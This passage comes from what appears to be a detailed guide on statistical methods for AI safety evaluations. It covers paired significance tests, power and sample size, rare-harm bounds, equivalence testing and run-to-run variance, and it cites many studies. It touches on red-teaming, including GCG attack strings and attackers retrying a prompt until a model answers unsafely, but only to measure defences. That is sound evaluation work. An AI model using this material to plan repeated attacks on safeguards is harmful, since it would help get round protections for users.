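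Dror and colleagues also surveyed the 180 experimental papers among the long papers at ACL 2017, a leading conference in the field. Only 63 reported a significance test, and 21 of those didn't name the test. Of the 42 that did, six used an unsuitable one. They counted a bootstrap on a small test set as a mistake, because the method assumes that the sample resembles the population it came from. A hundred prompts with 14 changes may well be too small a sample for that assumption to hold.

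### Why the interval and the test disagree

The paired interval of 0.8 to 15.2 excludes zero, which normally means p is below 0.05, but the exact test gives p = 0.057. Both calculations are correct and use the same data.

The exact test and the normal interval give different results here because 14 changed prompts can split in only a few ways. The exact test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, so it requires a split of 12 to 2 or more uneven, which a useless scaffold would produce 1.3% of the time. The normal interval also counts 11 to 3 as significant, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5.7%. No cut-off exists between these two, so the exact test is too strict here and the interval slightly too lenient.

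The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each interval contained it. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the theorem contained a single model's true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. In paired comparisons on small sets, every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals that contained the true difference less often than claimed.

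At 100 prompts, a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% matters mainly for borderline results like this one. The problem is worse when the rate of unsafe answers is near 0 or 100%, as it often is in safety tests. If a model gives no unsafe answers, the normal formula produces an interval of zero width, as though the developer had proved the model perfectly safe.

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software includes. It gives 7.0 to 19.8% for 12 unsafe answers in 100, and 0 to 3.7% for none in 100. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start with a range of plausible rates and update it with the data. For paired tests, they offer a Bayesian model that estimates both systems' rates and the correlation between them.

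A much simpler Bayesian calculation gives the same kind of answer. It uses only the 14 changed prompts and starts by treating every share of fixes from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 11 fixes and 3 breaks, the probability that the scaffold fixes more answers than it breaks is 98.2%. Unlike a p-value, this is a probability about the scaffold itself. It depends on the starting assumption, so a developer who thinks most safety methods do very little should end up less confident.

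Miller recommends the normal-approximation formulas that Bowyer and colleagues warn against, mostly because they are considering benchmarks of different sizes. Miller was writing about benchmarks with thousands of questions, where all the methods give nearly the same answer. In a paired safety test, the relevant number is how many labels changed, so a benchmark of 500 prompts with 14 changed labels has the same problem as a benchmark of 100 prompts.

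*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) cites Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), who argue that a less strict variant called mid-p is better than the exact McNemar test. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, and here it gives a p-value of 0.035. A developer who runs all of these tests can choose whichever result looks best, so the choice of test has to come before the results. The exact test is the safest default for a claim that a method works, with a paired interval beside it to show how large the gain might be.

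### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. In many safety benchmarks they are not, because the benchmark uses one template for many requests or several wordings of one request. Suppose a benchmark words a request for a shoplifting guide in five ways. If the scaffold fixes the model's response to one, it will probably fix the other four, and the developer will have learned about only one request.

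In Koehn's translation data, a single system's scores ranged from 21 to 37 when each test set was a block of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when the 300 sentences came from different parts of the collection. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and style, so a block of 300 contains less information than 300 scattered sentences.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. The developer subtracts the average gain from each prompt's gain and adds up the differences within each family of related prompts. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared family totals, divided by the number of prompts. If the gains within a family tend to vary together, the family totals are large and so is the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading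 test it was only 10% larger.

A rougher formula is useful for planning. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within families. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and ρ is 0.25 for the change scores. The design effect is then 2, so the test carries as much information as 50 independent prompts. The paired interval widens to about −2 to 18, which cancels the precision gained by pairing.

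A bootstrap should resample whole families, and a permutation test should swap whole families. Neither method helps much if there are only a few families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered standard errors were too small when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that included the families was reliable at every sample size.

Several answers to one prompt also form a family. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for this rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses for each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user would get a bad response.

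### How many prompts are enough

Miller's sample-size formula for a paired test is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

where δ is the true gain the developer wants to be able to detect and V is the variance of the per-prompt change scores. The two z values set the risk of error. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared bracket is 7.85. V includes both prompt variance and generation variance, and the second part shrinks if each system answers each prompt several times.

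With the invented test's V of 0.134 and a δ of 0.08, the formula gives 164 prompts. A version for McNemar's test, which allows for the slightly larger variance when the scaffold does nothing, gives about 170. The exact test needs a few more. If each system answered a separate set of prompts, the developer would need 326 prompts per system.

Smaller gains require many more prompts because δ is squared. The table assumes that the undefended model's unsafe rate is 20%. It also assumes that 14% of labels change regardless of the gain, because random generation could cause most of the changes.

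| True gain | Prompts, paired | Prompts for each system, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 170 | 326 |
| 4 points | 685 | 1,440 |
| 2 points | 2,740 | 6,040 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | 24,600 |

Miller works through a similar case and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions. He concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000, but few publicly available safety benchmarks are that large.

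The formula requires a guess about how many labels will change. Card and colleagues suggest basing it on results from development data, on past comparisons on the same benchmark or, if neither exists, on moderate assumptions. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark, two models' agreement rate on the development questions predicted their rate on the test questions almost perfectly. A safety developer could run both systems on 50 spare prompts and count the labels that change. A count from so few prompts is uncertain, so planning for a range of values is sensible.

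Developers can also estimate power by simulation instead of the formula, and this works for any test. In Card and colleagues' procedure, the developer assumes a table of outcomes, for instance 11% of answers fixed and 3% broken, then draws thousands of simulated test sets from it and runs the chosen test on each. Power is the share of these sets that give a significant result in the right direction. With 100 prompts and the exact McNemar test, this table gives a power of about 49%, so a developer would miss a real 8-point improvement about half the time.

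These calculations should use the smallest gain worth having, chosen before the test. Card and colleagues warn against computing power from the effect an experiment has just observed. A lucky gain also makes the power look high, so the calculation adds no information.

### What happens when tests are too small

The invented test shows how much low power can exaggerate significant effects. With its 14 changed prompts, the exact test gives a significant gain only if the split is 12 to 2 or better, a gain of at least 10 points. If the true gain were 5 points, any significant gain measured with 14 changes would be at least twice the true one. When journals and conferences prefer significant results, readers mostly see these inflated ones.

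Card and colleagues illustrate this with a test of whether people prefer one chatbot to another. Suppose 65% of the population prefers chatbot B. With a sample of 100 people, the test shows a significant preference more than 80% of the time. With 25 people, it does so only about 30% of the time, because at least 18 of them must choose B. The estimated preference is therefore at least 72% whenever the smaller sample gives a significant result.

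They also estimated the smallest improvement that standard language benchmarks could detect with 80% power. On WNLI, which has 147 questions, this was 5.3 points, but the average claimed improvement was only 1.7 points. On MRPC, which has 1,725 questions, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.6 points and the average claimed improvement was 0.6. Using a statistical model of typical improvements and agreement rates, they predicted that only 46% of published comparisons had adequate power. They relied on a model because most of the papers included no significance test or question-level results.

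Safety tests are often smaller than these. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size of a harmful-prompt set at 100 to 500, but they found that researchers often use only part of a set. They list papers with tests on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. Researchers often don't explain how they chose the subset, so results in two papers that name the same benchmark may come from different prompts.

Beyer and colleagues show how this affects a well-known claim about OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The paper on the method reported that OpenAI's o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than rival models and also refused fewer harmless requests. Their re-analysis compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public benchmarks in the paper, using scores read off a figure by counting pixels.

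| Benchmark | Prompts | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 313 | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 250 | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The difference on harmful requests is significant, at least with the automatic judge's labels, but the difference on harmless ones isn't, so the public data don't establish that o1 was better on both. Beyer and colleagues add that the paper's overall finding is still sound, because OpenAI also tested on larger internal sets.

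Their test was unpaired because the results appear only as totals in a figure. Pairing could have changed whether the XSTest difference was significant. Claude gave 10 more wrong answers than o1, so the exact McNemar test would have given a p below 0.05 if the two models disagreed on 20 prompts or fewer, but not if they disagreed on 22 or more. Publishing one label per prompt would have let readers count the disagreements.

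Beyer and colleagues also present a case for small prompt sets. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single prompt, so a university group may not have the compute to test 1,000. A small set is enough when the effect is large. The fall from 77.5% to 5.9% that Phan and colleagues reported for their interrupting method would be obvious on 20 prompts. But running two good defences on the same 50 prompts won't reliably show which is better if they differ by only a few points. Beyer and colleagues propose that benchmarks come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims.

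### Rare harms

Larger gains are easier to detect, but a model that is already fairly safe has little room for a large gain. In the exact McNemar test, five fixes and no breaks give p = 0.0625, while six fixes and no breaks give p = 0.03. If the undefended model produces fewer than six unsafe answers, no scaffold can show a significant gain at the 0.05 level, even if it fixes all of them. The safety reminder that Mia and colleagues tested on Qwen3.5-4B removed about five unsafe answers in 200, so a single run of 200 prompts might not have shown a significant gain even if the reminder had broken no safe answers.

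Kaur calculated the power of unpaired tests on public benchmarks when the unsafe rate is 1% and a new version halves it. Power is 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400. To reach 80%, a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts for each version, and a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs 3,679. Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed if the new version breaks nothing, but the developer still needs at least six fixes, and an 80% chance of getting them takes about 1,600 prompts.

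A test with no unsafe answers only puts an upper limit on the true unsafe rate. If that rate were 3%, a set of 100 prompts would still produce no unsafe answers about 5% of the time, so zero in 100 rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. More generally, zero in n rules out rates above about 3/n. Kaur puts the limit at 0.57% for AdvBench and 0.14% for a set of 2,100 prompts. A service that gets a million harmful requests a day would give 1,400 unsafe answers a day at a rate of 0.14%.

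The lower the unsafe rate a developer wants to rule out, the more prompts the test needs. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance that a model with an unacceptable unsafe rate passes by giving no unsafe answers. According to Kaur, this takes 299 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Most public benchmarks have enough prompts for the 1% rate, but none of the eight that Kaur examined has enough for 0.1%.

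Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind, comparing an unacceptable unsafe rate with one half as high. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. For the invented test's 100 prompts, the 1% comparison gives a factor of 1.7. A clean result counts for somewhat more if the alternative is a model that never gives unsafe answers, but it is still weaker evidence when the harm is rarer.

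The developer can base the required factor on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator judges that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. A clean result must then shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts for the 1% comparison and 92,097 when the higher rate is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks of any practical size can't provide this evidence for the rarest and most serious harms.

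A better attack can reduce the number of trials needed, because Kaur's argument depends on how differently an unsafe and an acceptable model respond to each trial. An attacker who can break nearly every unsafe model and hardly any acceptable one needs only a few attempts. But each attempt must be a whole campaign that starts from scratch. An expert who sends 100 messages and adjusts each to the last reply has run one trial, and counting it as 100 would make a failure to break the model look far more reassuring than it is.

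### Showing that two systems are equally safe

Developers sometimes want to show that two methods don't differ, for example that a method that uses less compute is as safe as the scaffold, or that a neutral review works as well as a safety review. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't support such a claim, because a small test easily misses a real difference.

Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that two systems differ by a meaningful amount. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then tries to reject two possibilities: that the cheaper method is worse by at least the margin, and that it is better by at least that much. If the developer can reject both at the 5% level, they can call the systems equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus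 the margin and plus the margin.

Suppose the three-sample refusal rule from the equal-compute comparison gives 11 unsafe answers on the 100 prompts, the scaffold gives 12, and the two systems disagree on nine prompts, five in one direction and four in the other. McNemar's test gives a p of 1. The standard error is 3.0 points, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to 5.9 points. Because the interval extends past the 5-point margin, the developer can't claim equivalence, even though the observed rates are almost identical.

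If the systems are equally safe and disagree on 9% of prompts, an equivalence test needs about 310 prompts for 80% power with a 5-point margin, and about 1,930 with a 2-point margin. A developer who only wants to show that the cheaper rule isn't worse needs just one of the equivalence test's two one-sided tests, which takes about 225 prompts with the 5-point margin. The developer must fix the margin before seeing the confidence interval, because otherwise they could choose one wide enough to pass, such as 6 points.

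A margin is also useful when a test is very large. With 25,000 prompts and 14% of labels changing, a gain of 0.6 points has a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.1 points. The gain is significant, but a company that had set 2 points as the smallest gain worth three model calls could leave the scaffold off.

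## Repeat the runs and report how much they differ

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, so the developer's 20 and 12 unsafe answers might have been 23 and 10. The standard errors in the previous section include this variation, but they combine it with variation from the choice of test prompts. Running each system several times separates the two and helps the developer decide whether to add runs or prompts.

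### What changes between runs

Token sampling is the most familiar source of variation, and a scaffold samples tokens at every call. A different draft gets a different critique, which leads to a different revision. The developer has to rerun the scaffold from the first call, because repeating only the last call would keep the same draft and critique.

Some tests also search for attacks. GCG, a widely used automated attack, adds a string to a harmful request and keeps swapping the string's tokens to make the model more likely to comply. A second search can find a stronger or weaker string. If the system includes a trained part, such as a verifier, retraining it with another seed will also change the results.

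| Source of change | What to repeat | Which prompts it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The answers | Each prompt separately |
| The scaffold's internal calls | The whole scaffold | Each prompt separately |
| Attack search | The search and the answers | Each prompt separately, or all together if they share one attack string |
| Hosted model at temperature 0 | The answers | Mostly each prompt separately, but a change by the provider affects all |
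| Training seed of a verifier or filter | The training and the whole test | All prompts together |

Testing on many prompts averages out random variation that is independent for each prompt, but not variation that all the prompts share, such as the effect of a verifier's training seed. Suppose that retraining a verifier with a new seed typically moves the unsafe rate by 3 points. A test with 10,000 prompts and one trained verifier would still leave the developer with about 3 points of uncertainty about the training method. But a company that will deploy this particular verifier can ignore the training seed, since it will never use the other verifiers.

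In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and always picked the most probable token when testing it. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. By their calculation, detecting the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These estimates are rough because they depend on a standard deviation from three runs, one of which went badly.

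### Variation at temperature 0

A model at temperature 0 can still give different answers to the same prompt, because rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks first, and all later tokens depend on that one. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found high unreliability at temperature 0 and attributes it to small differences that compound over tokens and turns. A scaffold can have the same problem, because each call's input includes text from earlier calls.

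Larsen compared the texts of five answers per prompt at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%. Most of the differences didn't affect the safety label, which changed on only 9.2% of prompts for Qwen.

With hosted models, the tester doesn't control the hardware. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, using settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. They suspect that one cause is that providers process several users' requests together.

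Users can't set the temperature on some hosted models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is one of them, and describes three runs of it on 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements, so results on individual items can vary even when the overall rate is steady.

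Providers can also interfere with a test. OpenAI flagged the account of Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) for political campaigning while they were running 440 harmful prompts on one of its hosted models for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They dropped the ten prompts that had probably caused the flag and continued with 430. The developer should alternate between the two systems during the test to limit such problems. If the undefended model runs this week and the scaffold next week, a change by the provider could look like an effect of the scaffold.

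### Split the variance

Score each unsafe answer as 1 and each safe answer as 0, and let p be the probability that a particular prompt gets an unsafe answer. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses a standard result called the law of total variance, which for such scores gives:

total variance = prompt variance + generation variance

m(1 − m) = average of (p − m)² + average of p(1 − p)

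Here m is the average of p over all prompts. The equation holds because the first average on the right equals the average of p² minus m², and the second equals m minus the average of p². Adding them cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m².

For the undefended model in the invented test, p is 1 for eight prompts, 0.5 for 24 and 0 for 68, so m is 0.2.

- The total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- The prompt variance is (8 × 0.8² + 24 × 0.3² + 68 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.10.
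- The generation variance is 24 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.06. Only the 24 wavering prompts contribute, because the others get the same label every time.

Dividing these variances by 100, the number of prompts, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4 points for the total variance and 2.4 points for the generation variance alone. A single run of the undefended model on the same 100 prompts will therefore usually have between 15 and 25 unsafe answers.

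Two runs of the undefended model disagree on an average of 12 prompts, half of the wavering ones. That is almost as many as the 14 changes the developer saw after adding the scaffold. The evidence for the scaffold is that 11 of those 14 changes were improvements.

In a real test the developer doesn't know p, but two runs are enough to estimate both parts of the variance. If 14 of 100 prompts get an unsafe answer in both runs, 12 in only one and 74 in neither, the generation variance is half the disagreement rate, or 0.06. The per-prompt averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.13. An average of two answers still contains half of the generation variance, so subtracting 0.03 gives the true prompt variance of 0.10.

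The correction matters most when comparing similar systems, whose prompt variance is small. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Sida Wang estimated the prompt variance of the difference between two models from five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Many papers estimate generation variance from the spread of the run totals, which discards most of the information in the individual answers. In one of Sida Wang's simulations, with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of the estimate based on run totals was about 500 times that of the estimate based on individual answers. Using individual answers assumes that the randomness in each prompt's answer is independent of the other prompts. That assumption fails for training seeds and shared attack strings, which affect many prompts at once, so measuring their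 variance requires repeating the training or the search.

### More runs or more prompts

If the developer runs a system K times on N prompts and averages the results, the variance of the measured unsafe rate is

(prompt variance + generation variance / K) / N

Extra runs soon stop improving the estimate of the undefended model's unsafe rate. Ten runs lower the standard error from 4.0 to 3.3 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.2.

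The result is very different for the gain. Suppose that the scaffold gives an unsafe answer in a quarter of runs on the wavering prompts and in three quarters of runs on the eight prompts that always got one without it. On average, this gives 12 unsafe answers, 11 fixes and 3 breaks, exactly as in the reported test. The true gain is then 0.25 on 32 prompts and zero on the other 68, so its prompt variance is only 0.0136. Each system has a generation variance of 0.06, so the generation variance of their difference is 0.12. Generation therefore accounts for about 90% of the variance in the paired comparison.

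| Runs of each system | Standard error, undefended rate | Standard error, gain | 95% interval around an 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.8 to 15.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 to 13.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 to 11.8 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 11.1 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.7 to 10.3 |

A test with 100 prompts and one run of each system has 80% power to detect a gain of about 10 points. Running each system five times reduces the detectable gain to about 5.4 points at the same power.

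*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found the same pattern in real benchmarks. Pairing removes much of the prompt variance but none of the generation variance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test with one run each. With pairing and averaging over many runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

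Whether prompt variance or generation variance is larger depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prompt variance was larger at temperature 0.2 and generation variance was larger at 0.8, though their total hardly changed. All of these data come from tests of correctness, so the proportions in safety tests may differ. For example, if a model always refuses or always complies with a given prompt, there is no generation variance to average away.

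Even when estimating the gain, adding prompts is better than repeating runs if it requires no extra resources. With 500 answers per system, the standard error of the gain is 1.6 points for 500 prompts run once and 1.9 points for 100 prompts run five times. For the undefended model's rate, the standard errors are 1.8 and 3.3 points.

But new prompts usually do cost something, because someone has to write them, check them for duplicates and perhaps search for an attack on each. The number of runs per prompt that gives the most precision for the money is

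K = √(generation variance / prompt variance × cost of a new prompt / cost of a run)

If a new prompt costs ten times as much as running it once, the best number of runs per prompt is about two for measuring the undefended rate and nine for measuring the gain.

Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the developer should average each prompt's labels before comparing the systems, then apply a paired test to the 100 averages.

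For some methods, the developer can remove generation variance without extra runs. An output filter can be run on the same answers that the undefended model gave, so every difference comes from the filter. If it blocks 8 of the 20 unsafe answers and nothing else, that counts as 8 fixes and no breaks, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.008. If the model generated new answers for the filter instead, chance alone would change about 12 labels. A critic can also start from the undefended model's draft, though its own calls are still random.

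### How much safety results vary

Larsen found that 18 to 28% of prompts changed label across 20 answers per prompt, five at each of four temperatures. A prompt counted as changed if even one answer got a different label. With five seeds at a fixed temperature, 7.8% of prompts changed label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, averaged over the four models. More seeds would have raised all of these figures.

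The share of prompts that change label also depends on the number of labels. Larsen's judge sorted answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and 24.9% of prompts changed label on average. With only two labels, this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and 11.4% if they count as safe. Some of the changes come from the judge itself, which sometimes gave different labels to identical texts.

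Most of the unstable prompts were copyright requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same label for 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. Two benchmarks of the same size can therefore have very different generation variance if they contain different kinds of requests. All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and the prompts are direct requests, so the results may not hold for larger models or jailbreak prompts.

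At temperature 1, the label of a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five answers on 90.3% of prompts. The unsafe rate from a single run can still be off by less than ten points, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This is sensible for deciding how a model treats each prompt, but a prompt with an unsafe probability of 0.5 has no correct label, however many answers the tester collects.

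Fraser and colleagues studied models after extra training on ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken their refusals. When they scored the same model five times at temperature 0.7, the results varied enough that a lucky run could affect a researcher's conclusions. They also trained each model five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of harmful requests when trained with one seed and 82% with another.

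Much of that nine-point gap probably comes from training. On 440 prompts, the standard error from sampling can't exceed 2 points at such rates, so sampling alone would typically make five runs span less than 5 points. However, the gap was also the widest of many that the researchers measured.

Some recent papers on defences report several seeds. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) strengthen the parts of a model that detect harm and produce refusals. Their method changes the weights, but testing it raises the same problems as testing an inference-time method. They ran six models with five seeds on 100 GCG attacks. The standard deviation between runs was at most 4.8 points, and most gains were far larger. For Mistral, the share of safe answers rose from 44.8% to 95.0%.

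The paper's single-run results are less consistent. In four tables, the undefended Llama 3 gives safe answers to 72, 75, 81 and 84% of GCG attacks. Chu and colleagues say variation between seeds can explain small discrepancies like these. But Llama 3 averaged 80.2% over the five seeds with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so 72% is almost three standard deviations below that mean. Something else probably differed between the runs, perhaps the attack strings. A reader who took the baseline from one table and the defended result from another could misjudge the gain by up to 12 points.

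### What an error bar covers

Many papers print a number after a ± sign without saying what it measures. For the undefended model in the invented test, it could be any of these:

| Reported number | Size in points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between runs | 2.4 | How far one run strays on the same prompts |
| Standard error of a five-run average | 1.1 | Generation variance in the average, on the same prompts |
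| Gap between best and worst of five runs | about 5.7 | Generation variance, but it grows to about 9 with 20 runs |
| Standard error over prompts, one run | 4.0 | Prompt and generation variance |
| Standard error over prompts, five-run averages | 3.3 | Prompt variance and a fifth of the generation variance |

The ordinary standard error from one run already includes generation variance, so adding the standard deviation between runs would count it twice.

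*The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for one test of a defence for diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many positions at once instead of writing one token after another. On 100 harmful requests combined with an attack, the attack's success rate fell from 51.7% to 42.7%. This nine-point fall is large relative to the standard deviations over three seeds, which were 0.6 and 3.1 points. But its paired 95% interval is wide, from 2.3 to 15.7 points, presumably because it also allows for the choice of the 100 requests.

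Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. If results are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With ten runs, the interval goes from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value.

Leaving out prompt variance is a common mistake. Sida Wang found it in Terminal-Bench, an AI agent test with fewer than 100 tasks. Its confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs, so they are correct only if the results are meant to apply to those tasks and no others.

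### Lessons from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem earlier, because changing the seed changes the whole training run. For the 2018 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and the difference was significant in a t-test. Many papers at the time compared algorithms using five runs or fewer.

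In *How Many Random Seeds?*, also from 2018, Cédric Colas and colleagues show how to calculate the number of runs a comparison needs. The method works like the sample-size calculation for prompts, with a standard deviation estimated from a few pilot runs. They warn that so few runs can easily understate the standard deviation, which makes the calculated number too low. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same kind of formula for their Greek models.

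*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), examines benchmarks with many tasks but only a few runs per task. It shows that comparing single scores can lead to different conclusions from comparisons that include the uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than an ordinary mean is, and it uses more of the data than a median.

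Interval estimates and power calculations also work for safety tests, but the interquartile mean doesn't, because it drops the prompts with the highest unsafe rates, which a safety test exists mainly to find. In the invented test, dropping the 25 prompts with the highest unsafe rates would remove all eight that always get an unsafe answer and most of those that sometimes do. The undefended model's unsafe rate would appear to be 7% instead of 20%.

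Repeating a safety test takes one more pass over the prompts instead of another training run, and each pass gives a label for every prompt instead of one score. Two five-run averages of the undefended model would typically differ by only about 1.5 points, so Henderson's problem is much milder here. The full problem applies if the system includes a trained part and the developer's claim is about the training method.

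### Small reasoning benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so one extra correct answer raises the score by about 3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent sampling on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points.

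They then retested several models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. OpenRS's developers had claimed improvements of 10 to 15% on some benchmarks. On the 30 questions from a 2024 competition, the original model averaged 28.7% over ten seeds, and the three OpenRS versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of these differences is significant. Of the methods they tested on that small model, only DeepScaleR gave large gains across benchmarks.

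Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. This is good advice for handling variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the prompt variance. On the 2025 competition, which also has 30 questions, the original model averaged 22.3% over ten seeds, compared with 28.7% on the 2024 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider the 2025 questions harder, and running more seeds on the 2024 questions would not have revealed the difference.

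Hardware also affected scores. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even though each result was an average over several seeds. A developer who runs the undefended model on one cluster and the scaffold on another could mistake this variation for a gain. Both systems should run on the same hardware and software.

### One try or many

An average over ten runs estimates the chance that a single request gets an unsafe answer. But an attacker who can send the same request k times needs only one unsafe answer. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single try of that prompt gets an unsafe answer.

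The unsafe rate alone isn't enough to calculate how many prompts will produce an unsafe answer within ten tries. In the invented test, the undefended model always refuses 68 of the 100 prompts, so ten tries produce an unsafe answer on only 32. If every prompt had a 20% chance of an unsafe answer, ten tries would produce one on 89.

With the probabilities assumed earlier for the scaffold, the gain shrinks as the attacker tries more often:

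| Tries per prompt | Prompts with an unsafe answer, undefended | With scaffold | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| 3 | 29 | 21.8 | 25% |
| 5 | 31.3 | 26.3 | 16% |
| 10 | 32 | 30.6 | 4% |

The scaffold makes unsafe answers rarer on 32 prompts but doesn't eliminate them on any, so it barely hinders an attacker who keeps trying. A different scaffold might always fix the eight stubborn prompts and leave the wavering ones unchanged. It would also average 12 unsafe answers per run, but after ten tries at each prompt, an average of 24 prompts would have produced at least one unsafe answer, compared with 30.6 under the first scaffold.

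Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a similar effect in mathematics, where extra tries help the model rather than an attacker. DeepScaleR scored 9.0 points higher than the model it was trained from with one try per question, but only 0.6 points higher with five tries and 0.2 with ten. Training had mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve.

Larsen's data suggest that retrying would often work against small models. In 454 combinations of a prompt and a model, about 13% of the total, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully. For these combinations, the median expected number of tries until the first such answer was two. This figure pools answers from four temperatures, and a real attacker may not be able to choose the temperature.

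The developer can estimate both quantities from the same runs, using the pool calculation from the equal-compute baseline. If a prompt gets 2 unsafe answers in 10 runs, its average rate is 20%, and the chance of at least one unsafe answer in three tries is about 53%. Reports that count a prompt as unsafe after any unsafe answer should give the number of tries, because the same model will look worse in a test with 20 tries than in one with five.

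## Separate tuning from testing and allow for many comparisons

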